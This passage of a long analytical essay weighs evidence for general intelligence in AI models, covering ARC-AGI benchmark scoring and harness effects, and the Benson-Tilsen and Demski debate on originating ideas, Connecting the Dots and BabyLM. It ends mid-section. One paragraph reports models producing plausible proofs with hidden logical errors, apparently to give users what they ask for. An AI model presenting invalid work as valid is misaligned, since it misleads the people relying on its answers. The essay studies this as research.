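People take about 30 seconds to solve an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that Chollet co-founded to run the tests. The puzzles were much harder for machines. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, scored about 20% with a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. The winner of the 2024 prize scored 53.5% with test-time training, in which a model adjusts its weights on the examples in each puzzle before it answers. The team MindsAI reached 55.5%, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), but it wasn't eligible for the prize because it didn't open-source its solution. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, then made large gains. Language models without that kind of reasoning still did badly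 in March 2026.

ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025. It kept the pairs of grids and added a new set of tasks meant to measure harder reasoning more finely (*ARC-AGI-2*). Some require solvers to apply several rules in sequence or work out what a symbol stands for. The puzzles take people about five minutes each on average.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to experiment to work out the rules, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

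The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time:

level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²

A model that takes 20 actions where people need 10 gets 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. A ratio above 1.15 earns no extra credit, so one lucky shortcut can't dominate the result. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first is worth one fifteenth of the score and the last five fifteenths. If a model matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth, it scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or about 47%.

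This captures one part of Chollet's formula, the experience a player needs within the game. It leaves out what a model learned beforehand and, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, the computation that goes into each move. To limit the effect of earlier learning, the designers tried to make the games unfamiliar. As one check, ARC Prize treated two games as too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

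ARC Prize states that humans solve 100% of the games, but a typical person doesn't score 100%. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them finished every level. OpenAI estimates from the published logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, though OpenAI has an interest in the comparison.

These are the main results so far:

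| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Competition winner | about 20% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Best competition entry (MindsAI) | 55.5% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% |
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | 3.0% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Competition winner | 24% |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Best single model | 37.6% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
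| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

Astra's 95.0% comes from OpenAI's own table. The July results are from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the two September results on ARC-AGI-3 are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Besides the December 2025 figure for ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize reported 54% for a system that ran a model in a loop to refine its answers.

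The most obvious explanation for the rise in the table is that models have become much better at learning unfamiliar tasks. Better software around the models or training on similar puzzles could also account for part of it.

### What the harness contributed

A model's harness is the software around it during a test. The harness controls what the model sees at each step, what it can remember and which tools it can use. ARC Prize was wary of harnesses from the start because a harness can contain a good deal of its designer's intelligence.

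ARC Prize had evidence for this worry. It hired researchers to build harnesses for three of the public games and then ran them on the rest of the public set. A harness from Duke University let the model write Python code to search and process the record of its earlier moves. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. The test is meant to measure general ability, which a strategy that helps on only some games does not demonstrate.

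The paper also concludes that models had no serious difficulty perceiving the grids, since the right harness was enough to get a high score. That doesn't quite follow, because code that extracts information from a grid may reduce how much the model has to perceive. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues the opposite, that results on ARC-AGI-3 depend on perception rather than planning.

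OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported in July that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving it only its past actions and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarises a long conversation so that the model can continue. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about one sixth as many output tokens.

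It is hard to call this cheating, because we wouldn't take a person's low score as a measure of how well they learn if they lost their train of thought after every move. The Decoder reported that Chollet largely accepted the point. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to any of the developer's customers, provided that the settings and cost are clear. ARC Prize now publishes results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward the notes the model keeps. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use its developer's own methods for preserving reasoning and compacting the conversation.

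For Astra the difference was very large:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasizes this comparison and notes that many people, including TNW's own reporters, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the figures came from different harnesses.

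But the title is overstated. Better memory helps a model only if it has worked out something useful to remember, and in the Standard harness, where the comparison is fair, the score still rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored 38.3% even on the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones Astra played.

The "none" row is still odd. If the setting means that Astra produces no private reasoning, the harness would have little reasoning to preserve, and most of the 61-point gain would have to come from how the harness handles the game's history. ARC Prize's results don't separate the two effects or explain why Astra scored twice as high in the Standard harness with no reasoning as with a little.

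The right score depends on what we want to know. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should manage with the Standard harness, and that harness is better for comparing companies. The Provider Adapter score seems more informative about whether the model can learn an unfamiliar game, because nothing ARC Prize says about that harness suggests that it contains advice on how to play. The boundary between model and harness also moves over time. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* notes that outsiders first asked GPT-3 to reason step by step, and OpenAI later built this into o1.

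### Practice on similar puzzles

The designers of the first two tests kept the scored puzzles private so that models couldn't memorise the answers, but developers can still generate millions of similar puzzles. They can have a model write and solve the puzzles, check the solutions with a program, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After enough of this training, a private puzzle may be so similar to ones the model has practised that the model has little left to learn during the test.

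In the 2025 competition, NVIDIA's winning team used artificially generated puzzles and test-time training to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2 with a model of only 4 billion parameters. A few months earlier, o3, a more versatile and presumably far larger model, had scored 3.0%. By Chollet's own argument, some of the smaller model's skill came from its training data rather than from an ability to learn unfamiliar tasks.

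ARC Prize thinks frontier models have been trained on the first two tests too, whether or not their developers intended it. It cites the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". These match ARC's colour code, but the prompt contained only grids of digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, so Gemini's training data must have included ARC material. This is weaker evidence of heavy training on the puzzles, because the code appears in much public discussion of the test, and a model could have learned it there without being trained on any extra puzzles.

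ARC-AGI-3 has better protection. Only 25 of its 135 games are public, and the 110 hidden ones are harder and use mostly different mechanics. ARC Prize never includes public-game scores in its official leaderboard. Even a program that replays recorded human moves can get 100% on the public games, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho that reached 100% in July. But all the games share a format and a set of design principles, so a company could use its own designers or models to build thousands of games in the same style.

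ARC Prize's policy is to report results only for systems that nobody has specially prepared for the test, but it doesn't discuss in its analysis of Astra whether OpenAI trained the model on similar games. ARC Prize also has ties to the companies it tests. When it set up an independent academic panel to audit its scoring, it disclosed that five AI labs had sponsored the development of ARC-AGI-3.

Scores rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months, but a rise that fast could happen either because models became better at learning or because developers were targeting a well-known benchmark.

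### Signs that Astra was learning

Some of the evidence is in how Astra played. In the notes it kept between moves, it invented a shorthand for each game, with symbols for the objects, the rules and the next steps in its plan. One note lists which mechanisms to lengthen or shorten, in what order and by how much. When ARC Prize let it write code in another harness, it started a maze game by writing a program to find routes, then added programs for handling combat, tracking moving patrols and comparing its predictions with what happened. A player learning the game would probably do something like this.

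In the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This rules out blind trial and error, which takes many actions. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

The comparison slightly favors the model. The rules don't penalize thinking, so Astra can plan indefinitely before each move, whereas a person in a 90-minute session may find it quicker to press a key and see the result. ARC Prize also paid its testers for each game they solved, not for using few actions. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, compared with roughly $13 for each game a person attempted, before bonuses. Astra may be using a lot of computing to do what people do with a little experience. That still counts as learning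 from few examples, but it isn't efficient in every sense.

The notes also don't show how much prior knowledge Astra had. A person who has played hundreds of puzzle games will also form theories quickly in the next one. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) suggests using the ARC tests to examine more than the final score. Researchers can make controlled changes to the static puzzles to see whether the model still applies the right abstraction, and they can use the games to see whether it revises its theory when the evidence contradicts it. A game that changed one rule halfway through would be a good test. A model that was learning from what it saw should soon change its plan, but one that was relying on a familiar type of game might not.

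Success in games that nobody designed as a benchmark would also be useful evidence. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. But the game is a sequel, and players have written a great deal about the original.

I think the results together make it hard to argue that current models only retrieve stored solutions, because the hidden games were new and Astra had to discover their rules by playing. The results don't show how far this ability extends beyond short puzzle games, and practice on that kind of game may explain much of it.

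### The goalpost charge

Critics of ARC complain that whenever models do well on one version, the organisers produce a harder one and announce that machines still fall short. ARC Prize doesn't really deny that it responds to models' progress with harder versions. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between AI and human-level intelligence as "definitionally a moving target", and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says every version aims to be "easy for humans, hard for AI".

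This method of choosing tasks makes a low first score nearly inevitable. If designers look for things that people can do and current models can't, they will find some unless models can already do everything. The 0.50% score in March therefore showed that such tasks still existed, but not how common or important they were. How long each version lasts is more informative. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years. On ARC-AGI-2, scores went from 3.0% to 95.0% in sixteen months. ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months if we accept the Provider Adapter result. Whatever the score on the latest version, if designers find it harder each time to come up with tasks that people can do and models can't, the gap between people and models is closing.

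ARC Prize's standard has been more consistent than the critics suggest. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and no single version of its benchmark tests that. It said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and repeated this when Astra came close to one. ARC Prize calls Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but notes that the games are small, predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most of the world. The next version may test open-ended innovation or whether AI can improve itself.

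The charge is stronger against what ARC Prize and others concluded from the low scores. At the launch, ARC Prize (2026) described the result as a gap between AI that follows instructions and AI that can "genuinely explore, learn, and adapt". *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, published the same month, drew a similar lesson from a trial version of the games, on which the best system had scored 12.58%. It concluded that even systems good at static puzzles could not learn on their own, an ability central to human intelligence. Four months later, changing two memory settings tripled a model's score, which showed that some of the apparent inability to learn came from a harness that kept discarding what the model had learned.

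Failing a test can reasonably be taken to show that an ability is missing, even if passing doesn't show that it is present, as with an eye test for pilots. This requires the organisers to rule out other causes of failure, which they couldn't do in March.

### Learning over minutes and over months

Even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would be evidence only about learning over a short time. The median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes, and nobody had more than half an hour. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* says that the games make the same demands as real-world tasks, namely novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. Many real-world tasks also require months of continued improvement.

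Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence (accumulated knowledge and practised method) from fluid intelligence (the ability to deal with new problems). The two are correlated in people, partly because nobody has time to memorise everything. Models can absorb vastly more, so Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks we overestimate their fluid intelligence when we judge them as we would a person with the same knowledge. He divides fluid intelligence into a short-term kind, which he suggests calling adaptation, and a long-term kind, which is roughly how much a system gains from each piece of experience over a longer period. He thinks models are relatively stronger at the short-term kind.

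A new employee can follow an unfamiliar procedure on the first morning after seeing it once. By the end of the year, they have learned which customers exaggerate and which reports nobody reads, and they are much better at the job. A model can follow a new procedure by keeping the instructions in its input, but improving over a year is harder because of the weakness behind GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage. Compaction let Astra keep playing through a game of a few hundred moves, but that is weak evidence that it would work for a year in an office.

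One objection to Greenblatt is that models are worse at long tasks simply because their training included enormous numbers of short tasks and almost no long ones. If so, developers could reduce the weakness by supplying longer tasks. Greenblatt partly agrees, but he thinks that people who had only ever done school projects of about eight hours could probably learn to carry out a year-long one, with some trouble at the start and no training beyond the work itself. A critic who had taught philosophy replied that students who had only written short essays did struggle with long ones, and that people who do research well have usually completed a few projects of similar length before.

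Both explanations could be right, since needing two or three long projects to become competent is still very efficient learning by the standards of current models. To help separate them, researchers could give a model a job that lasts several weeks, with rules it has never seen, and measure how much it improves from the first week to the last. They could then compare models that had trained on other kinds of long tasks with models that had not. If only the models with that training improved, and only on jobs like the ones they had practised, Chollet's objection to skill gained through extensive training would also apply to long-term learning.

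## The case that good answers do not reveal where understanding comes from

Someone can accept that current models are broadly competent and that Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games, but still doubt that either fact is good evidence of general intelligence. On this view, that depends on where the competence came from. If people did the original thinking and a model absorbed the results, the model could be very useful but unable to do that kind of thinking itself.

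Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in a 2023 essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. He defended it in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a long written dialogue with Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher. Demski began the dialogue thinking there was at least a 50% chance that AI would surpass people at almost everything by about 2030, and ended at about 30%. Benson-Tilsen put the chance that the AI companies' current line of research would achieve this by then at less than 4%.

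### The broken inference

Category theory is a branch of mathematics about objects and the arrows between them. If someone clearly explains what category theorists mean by a "product", we would expect them to recognise one in a new setting. For example, if the objects are whole numbers, with an arrow from one number to another whenever the first divides the second, the product of 12 and 18 is 6, their greatest common divisor. We would also expect them to work out what happens if the setting changes. If we removed the number 6, the remaining common divisors would be 1, 2 and 3. Neither 2 nor 3 divides the other, so 12 and 18 would no longer have a product.

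Benson-Tilsen calls this feel for how mathematical objects behave "intuitive physics". In a person, good sentences about category theory are strong evidence of it, because people rarely learn to produce such sentences without working with the objects. He says this inference does not hold for language models.

He thinks this is because developers optimise for tasks that are short, easy to score and have many examples. Adapting an idea to a new problem over several months has none of these features. It is also harder to describe than a solved exam question, so people tend to leave it out when they discuss what models can do.

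Demski had noticed something similar by mid-2025. When he used a model as an interactive textbook on category theory, he found no flaws in its explanations, but it made basic mistakes once his questions stopped resembling textbook examples. He compares it to a student who has memorised the textbook but never done the exercises. Good answers don't guarantee understanding in people either, which is one reason examiners ask follow-up questions. Demski hadn't yet tried this with models trained to reason at length, and models have become much better at mathematics since.

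The inference fails, so we lose one reason to think that models have intuitive physics, but they may still have it. We could test for it directly by changing problems in ways that the training text is unlikely to cover, as with the missing 6.

### The missing update

When chatbots first held good conversations, many people concluded that someone had built a surprisingly intelligent machine. Benson-Tilsen agrees, but thinks they should also have concluded that good conversation takes less general intelligence than they had assumed. He calls this second conclusion the "missing update".

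The numbers in this example are invented. Before encountering any chatbot, an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new system has general intelligence, and a 90% chance that expert conversation requires general intelligence. If it does, a system without general intelligence will always fail at expert conversation. If it doesn't, such a system has a 50% chance of succeeding. A system with general intelligence always succeeds.

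The observer then has a good conversation with the system, but the system later fails at something a child could do. The observer thinks such a failure has a 10% chance of happening if the system has general intelligence and an 80% chance if it doesn't.

| Belief | At first | After the conversation | After the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system has general intelligence | 10% | 69% | 22% |
| Expert conversation requires general intelligence | 90% | 62% | 20% |

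The conversation moves both beliefs. Someone who kept the second at 90% would be treating the system's fluency as better evidence than it is.

Demski accepts a good deal of this. He had expected this level of fluency to come with much more understanding. But he also takes seriously the possibility that the usual conclusion is right and that current models are like the first aeroplanes, which were real aeroplanes with many faults. In the example, this means that an early general intelligence might well fail at a child's task. Raising the chance of that failure from 10% to 50% raises the final probability that the system has general intelligence from 22% to 58%. Nobody has a good way to estimate the chance of failure, since there are no earlier machines to compare.

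Benson-Tilsen later said he would add a comparison with search engines. A search engine can bring up an excellent poem after a few keystrokes, and someone who didn't know that a person wrote it would think computing had advanced enormously. A language model is a harder case because it combines material from its training data and often produces text that nobody wrote, so we can't settle where the understanding came from by finding the original.

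### Copying an idea and originating it

According to Benson-Tilsen, people can get an idea by copying it or by originating it. A child who works out alone that two odd numbers always add up to an even one has originated that idea, even though people have known it for thousands of years. Benson-Tilsen thinks children learn what a chair is in much this way, forming the concept largely by themselves and attaching the word to it afterwards, whereas a language model takes the concept from people's writing. For him, asking whether a machine has general intelligence means asking whether it can originate ideas.

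This demand differs from requiring revolutionary discoveries, which Chen and colleagues refused to do because so few people make them. A reader of the dialogue objected similarly that hardly any humans expand the frontier of knowledge. Benson-Tilsen answered that nearly every child builds their own conceptual world, and that the results look unimpressive only because earlier people already had the easy ideas.

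Benson-Tilsen doubts that a model can learn to originate ideas by training on the writing of people who do so, because that writing mostly leaves out the process. A mathematician publishes a tidy proof and omits the false starts, the half-formed ideas and the small hunches that led them to drop one approach for another. A few, such as George Pólya and Jacques Hadamard, wrote about how mathematicians think, but introspection reveals only part of the process. Demski agrees that text reveals little about the inner workings of a mind, but he expects models to pick up enough of the relevant habits anyway. Training on checkable tasks also lets models learn from their own false starts.

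The distinction is also harder to apply than the chair example suggests. Claude tracks its position in a line using spiral-shaped structures that no human author wrote about, so it can't have copied them. They arose in training because they helped with prediction, which means models do originate something.

Benson-Tilsen could reply that people can adapt the concept of a chair to any number of purposes, while a mechanism for tracking line length may serve only one. That seems a fair reply, but it changes the standard to how far the system can adapt a concept, regardless of where the concept came from, and researchers can test that.

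### Why benchmarks may miss it

Benson-Tilsen thinks benchmarks are especially bad at detecting this ability. A good benchmark task is short, has a clear right answer and resembles the other tasks in its set. These features keep the test quick and cheap to run and score, but he argues that they also make a task a poor indicator of general intelligence.

He contrasts this with evolution. A genetic change that slightly alters how a brain develops tends to spread if its owner, after living with it for twenty years, leaves more descendants. This holds whether the change improved thoughts that take half a second or projects that take five years. AI training mostly rewards single attempts at short tasks, and researchers choose their methods partly by what works in small training runs. He therefore expects machines to become very good at tasks that give quick feedback and to lag elsewhere.

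His view allows for AI to have much practical success. He wrote that he wouldn't be very surprised if self-driving cars started working soon, or if AI took over jobs such as managing vending machines. High scores and wide use would therefore be weak evidence against his view, so it is important to know what would be stronger evidence.

### What he predicted

Benson-Tilsen listed three things that he thought language models probably wouldn't do in the next few years:

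- come up, unaided, with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting and relevant as those of human mathematicians
- do insightful science unaided
- perform as well as the models of the time with 300 times less training data

Whether models have done the first two would take too long to cover here. The number in the third doesn't reflect his claim that a model trained on only ten times as many books as a well-read person has read by the age of 40 couldn't match the leading models. In the dialogue, he said that perhaps he should have written 1,000 or 3,000.

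Suppose that person reads an 80,000-word book every week from age 10 to 40. That is about 125 million words, and ten times that is 1.25 billion. DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens are roughly 11 trillion words if a token averages three quarters of a word. Cutting that by a factor of 300 leaves 37 billion words, still about 30 times the 1.25 billion. A developer could therefore prove the published prediction wrong without coming near the result that he thought impossible.

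A developer could also meet the target without building a model that learns from less data, by training a small model on the internal activations of a large one and saying that it needed very little text. Benson-Tilsen points out that one could even copy the large model's weights and claim to have used no data at all. The same objection would apply to training on text that a larger model wrote, which is now common practice. A fair test would have to exclude all three methods.

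### Why he distrusts a single decisive test

Loopholes like these are one reason Benson-Tilsen dislikes being asked to name one task that would change his mind. A task that seems to need original thought may turn out to be well covered in the training text, or to have a solution that needs little creativity. If he then dismisses the result, people accuse him of moving the goalposts.

He also thinks the demand is unreasonable in itself. Courts decide what a defendant intended, and researchers decide which problems are interesting, without stating either judgement precisely enough to bet on. He would like people to recall times when they thought hard and creatively, ask what made the thinking work, and consider whether a given program is likely to be doing the same.

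He is right that a judgement can be sound even if it is hard to turn into a test. But courts set rules in advance and leave the verdict to people with no stake in the outcome, rather than to the prosecutor, and a similar arrangement could work here. For the first prediction, mathematicians could rate a concept alongside concepts from their colleagues without knowing where it came from.

Benson-Tilsen accepted one precise test. A commenter proposed a system that solves more than 95% of International Mathematical Olympiad problems after training without human proofs, problems or libraries of mathematics, starting from only the basic axioms of set theory. Benson-Tilsen said this would be "really crazy to see" and would probably mean the system could produce interesting concepts. He was much less sure what a score above 25% would mean, because he didn't know how many of the problems need new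 concepts and how many can be solved by long but routine manipulation.

### Demski's replies

Demski thinks current models are slightly creative, and more training and better methods will make them more so. He divides creativity into three parts. The first is combining learned concepts in useful new ways, which models can do to some extent and which he expects to improve as they grow. The second is forming new concepts while working on an unfamiliar subject. He is less sure models can do this, and expects progress to depend more on new methods. The third is producing a real innovation. He finds it hard to judge whether models ever do this, because almost any innovation can look obvious afterwards.

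Because of that difficulty, he complains that "creativity" may come to mean whatever machines can't do yet. He compares this to the "god of the gaps", the practice of crediting God with whatever science hasn't explained, so that God's role shrinks with every discovery. The definition can also be too broad. If any result that nobody had written down counted as creative, a calculator would be creative whenever it multiplied two numbers that nobody had multiplied before.

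Benson-Tilsen has an answer to this, though he gives it little emphasis. He says an AI's output can have at most two of three qualities: being novel and useful, being better than what people do, and reflecting understanding that carries over to other fields. One clear case with all three would prove him wrong. This is a better standard than "creativity" because it doesn't shift with each new result, although people would still argue about the third quality.

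Demski also replies that some failures may come from what developers reward. When he asked models to prove new theorems, they usually wrote a plausible proof with a basic logical error, often assuming what they were supposed to prove. Later models made the same kind of error in places harder to spot. Demski suspects that the models can recognize a valid step well enough, but have been trained to give people what they ask for, even when the honest answer is that they have no proof.

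Researchers could check this by rewarding a model during training for admitting that it is stuck, then giving it the same theorems. If it began to find valid proofs, the earlier incentives had been hiding its ability to prove them. If it only admitted defeat more often, it would be more honest but still lack that ability.

Size is another possible explanation for the models' trouble with unfamiliar problems. Larger models generally learn more from the same data. Demski suggests thinking of the models of 2025 as parrots that had read the whole internet, and a parrot might struggle with unfamiliar problems because its brain is small rather than because of a basic flaw in how it learns.

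Mateusz, who attended an earlier live discussion between the two, thought these replies were like whack-a-mole. Benson-Tilsen names a weakness, Demski suggests a remedy, and at some point Demski ought to expect weaknesses that nobody has named. Demski replied that researchers trying to make AI more capable can fail and try again, so they don't need a complete theory first. This works for weaknesses that researchers can see, but if Benson-Tilsen is right about benchmarks, researchers rarely measure the most important one.

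### Whether combining existing knowledge is enough

Demski also argues that the missing creativity may not matter much. He imagines a model that contains the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning everything that follows from what people already know. It would answer questions better than every human expert in their own field, even though all its ideas were already implicit in its sources.

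Another commenter pointed out that this is far too generous. The consequences of the axioms of set theory include every theorem anyone could prove from them, so no real system could contain them all. Demski agreed that he should have limited the amount of computation. With that limit, a system has to choose which of countless deductions are worth making, and choosing well may be a large part of what people mean by creativity.

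Demski's more practical version keeps people involved. AI researchers have published many ideas that nobody has combined or properly tried, because turning an idea into working software is slow. A professor's plan might take several generations of graduate students thirty years to build. If models could reduce that to a few weeks, people could try all the old ideas and learn from the results. He gives a 30% chance that this would lead to strongly superhuman AI within a few more years, even if the models contribute little originality.

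Benson-Tilsen agrees that this would speed up research, but doubts that it would more than double the pace of the part that matters. He thinks the missing ideas are the kind that most researchers never have and a lucky one has once. He compares Demski's forecast to watching carriages go from one horse to two, four and eight, and concluding that horses will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but only after engineers invented engines.

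Neither of them has much evidence about how many ideas are missing. Even if Demski's argument works, it is about what models may soon bring about, and a tool that helps people build general intelligence need not have general intelligence itself. Near the end, Demski partly concedes that what models can bring about depends on what abilities they have, saying that a wave of innovation by AI may not arrive if current models have no creativity at all.

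### The "connect-the-dots" experiments

Demski's main experimental evidence that models have a little creativity is *Connecting the Dots* (2024), by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues. The paper tests whether a model can use hints scattered across many documents to recover a fact that developers had removed from its training text.

In one of their five tasks, the researchers gave a model further training on documents that each gave the distance between an unnamed city and a known one. The distances might be 340 kilometres to London, 880 to Berlin and 1,050 to Madrid, each in a separate document. Afterwards the model could state that the city was Paris and use that fact to answer other questions. The researchers put no worked examples in the prompt and didn't let the model reason in writing first, so it must have combined the distances during training or while producing its answer.

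Other models in *Connecting the Dots* trained only on the results of individual coin flips could then say whether the coin was biased. Models that saw only pairs of inputs and outputs from an unknown function could write a definition of the function and work backwards from an output to its input. For example, the definition for the pairs (2, 7), (5, 10) and (11, 16) would be "add 5". Demski says that models could do this only sometimes, so the skill wasn't dependable.

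Benson-Tilsen isn't impressed by the experiments because he thinks they show a model attaching a new label to something it already had. He also suspected that Demski had skimmed the paper and believed too much of it. Demski said he had talked to one of its authors instead of reading it, and he called Benson-Tilsen's dismissal another god-of-the-gaps argument.

Benson-Tilsen has the better reading on the narrow point. The model already knew about Paris, biased coins and addition, so it had to find which familiar concept fitted the evidence, whereas a child learning what a chair is has to form a new concept. But the experiments are evidence against the cruder view that models only repeat statements from their training text, because no document stated the answer. Choosing among familiar options can still take inference, as it does when a detective works out which of several known suspects committed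 a murder.

The function task could come closer to what Benson-Tilsen asks for. If no short combination of familiar operations could express the hidden rule, the model would have to build something new to represent it. Researchers could make the rules steadily stranger and see whether the model's success declined gradually or stopped as soon as familiar concepts were no longer enough.

### BabyLM and learning from less text

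The other evidence they argue over comes from BabyLM, an annual competition that began in 2023. Entrants train language models on about as much text as a child might encounter, up to 100 million words in the main track and 10 million in a smaller one. DeepSeek-V3's training text was more than 100,000 times the higher limit. Entrants may now train on the text up to ten times but can use as much computing as they like, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). The organisers hope to make training cheaper and to find out which features of human learning help people learn language so efficiently, as *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) explains.

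Two of the main tests are BLiMP and GLUE. BLiMP consists of pairs of sentences such as "The dogs by the gate bark" and "The dogs by the gate barks", and a model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

In the first round, many entries scored close to humans and to Llama 2 on these tests, though none fully reached the human level. Llama 2 had trained on about 2 trillion tokens. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) concludes that the scores on BLiMP reflect real grammatical generalisation. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) supports this with evidence that models from the 2024 round learned a wide range of grammatical constructions, including some that look alike. For example, "so heavy that it broke the shelf" and "so glad that it worked" have the same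 pattern, but the words after "that" give a result in the first and a cause in the second.

Charpentier and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that entries in two tracks beat the best methods of earlier years. The most effective entries changed the model's design or its training task. One winner in the smaller track, for example, adjusted which words it hid from the model as training went on. Many entries arranged the text in a helpful order, as a teacher might, but this was less successful. Entries that used more computing didn't always do better.

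Training models on images as well as text, which is closer to a child's experience, has helped less than one might expect. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Wilcox and colleagues, 2024) reports that no entry trained on both beat the organisers' baselines, and none did in 2025 either.

Demski says BabyLM did the most to persuade him that the inefficiency of language models isn't fundamental. He had thought their design forced them to memorise many cases where a person would learn one general rule. If so, a model trained on a human amount of text shouldn't be able to reach the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, yet BabyLM models did. Since the entrants had small budgets, he thinks a large company might reach the level of GPT-4 in the same way. Benson-Tilsen replied that he didn't see the point, because GPT-2 is much worse than current models.

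Demski's point is stronger than that response implies, and nothing in BabyLM comes close to refuting the third prediction. The results are good evidence that these models don't need trillions of words to learn grammar, but much weaker evidence about the rest of what current models do. Grammar may be the easiest part to learn from little text, because almost every sentence contains examples of it, whereas a given fact about chemistry or a method of proof may appear only a few times in 100 million words.

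Demski's extrapolation depends on whether the savings last as the target rises. A company could test this by using the best BabyLM methods to train models on 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion words, then comparing them with ordinary models trained on more text. If a method that needs 50 times less text at the smallest size still needed 50 times less at the largest, the extrapolation would look reasonable. If the advantage shrank to a factor of 2, the BabyLM result would mostly be about grammar.

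Benson-Tilsen himself calls data efficiency a sideline. He would be greatly surprised if a model matched GPT-4 after training on no more text than a person could read in ten lifetimes, and this would "somewhat" shorten his forecast of the time until general intelligence. Models that regularly originated interesting concepts would change his forecast much more.

### What each side would have to show

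Benson-Tilsen would have to show that the failures he points to have a common cause that persists when training changes. At the moment, a model's mistake on an unfamiliar problem could come from a lack of original thought, a habit of pleasing the user, or the model being too small. His explanation would be much more convincing if larger models trained with better incentives kept failing on problems that need new concepts while improving on equally long problems that don't. He would also have to sort the problems into these two groups before seeing the results.

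Demski would have to show that the slight creativity he sees is an early form of the ability in dispute. A model may find familiar concepts in increasingly complicated evidence without ever forming a new one. He would need cases in which a model forms a concept that was absent from its training text and then uses it on problems other than the one that prompted it. Such cases would also have to become more common in later models.

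One experiment could help both of them. Benson-Tilsen suggested removing every mention of angular momentum from a model's training text, while keeping momentum and rotation, and then testing whether the model could grasp the idea from a few examples. He later decided this was too vague, because related ideas have such tangled histories that it isn't clear what else to remove. Training a model only on text written before a concept existed would avoid most of that problem. But old text is scarce, so the model would have to learn a lot from little data, which is what BabyLM's entrants are trying to achieve.

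## Original mathematics and science as a test

Mathematics offers a more natural test of whether a model can originate an idea than removing angular momentum from its training text would. Mathematicians have many precise questions that nobody has answered, and a model that answers one can't have copied a published solution.

### Known answers and open problems

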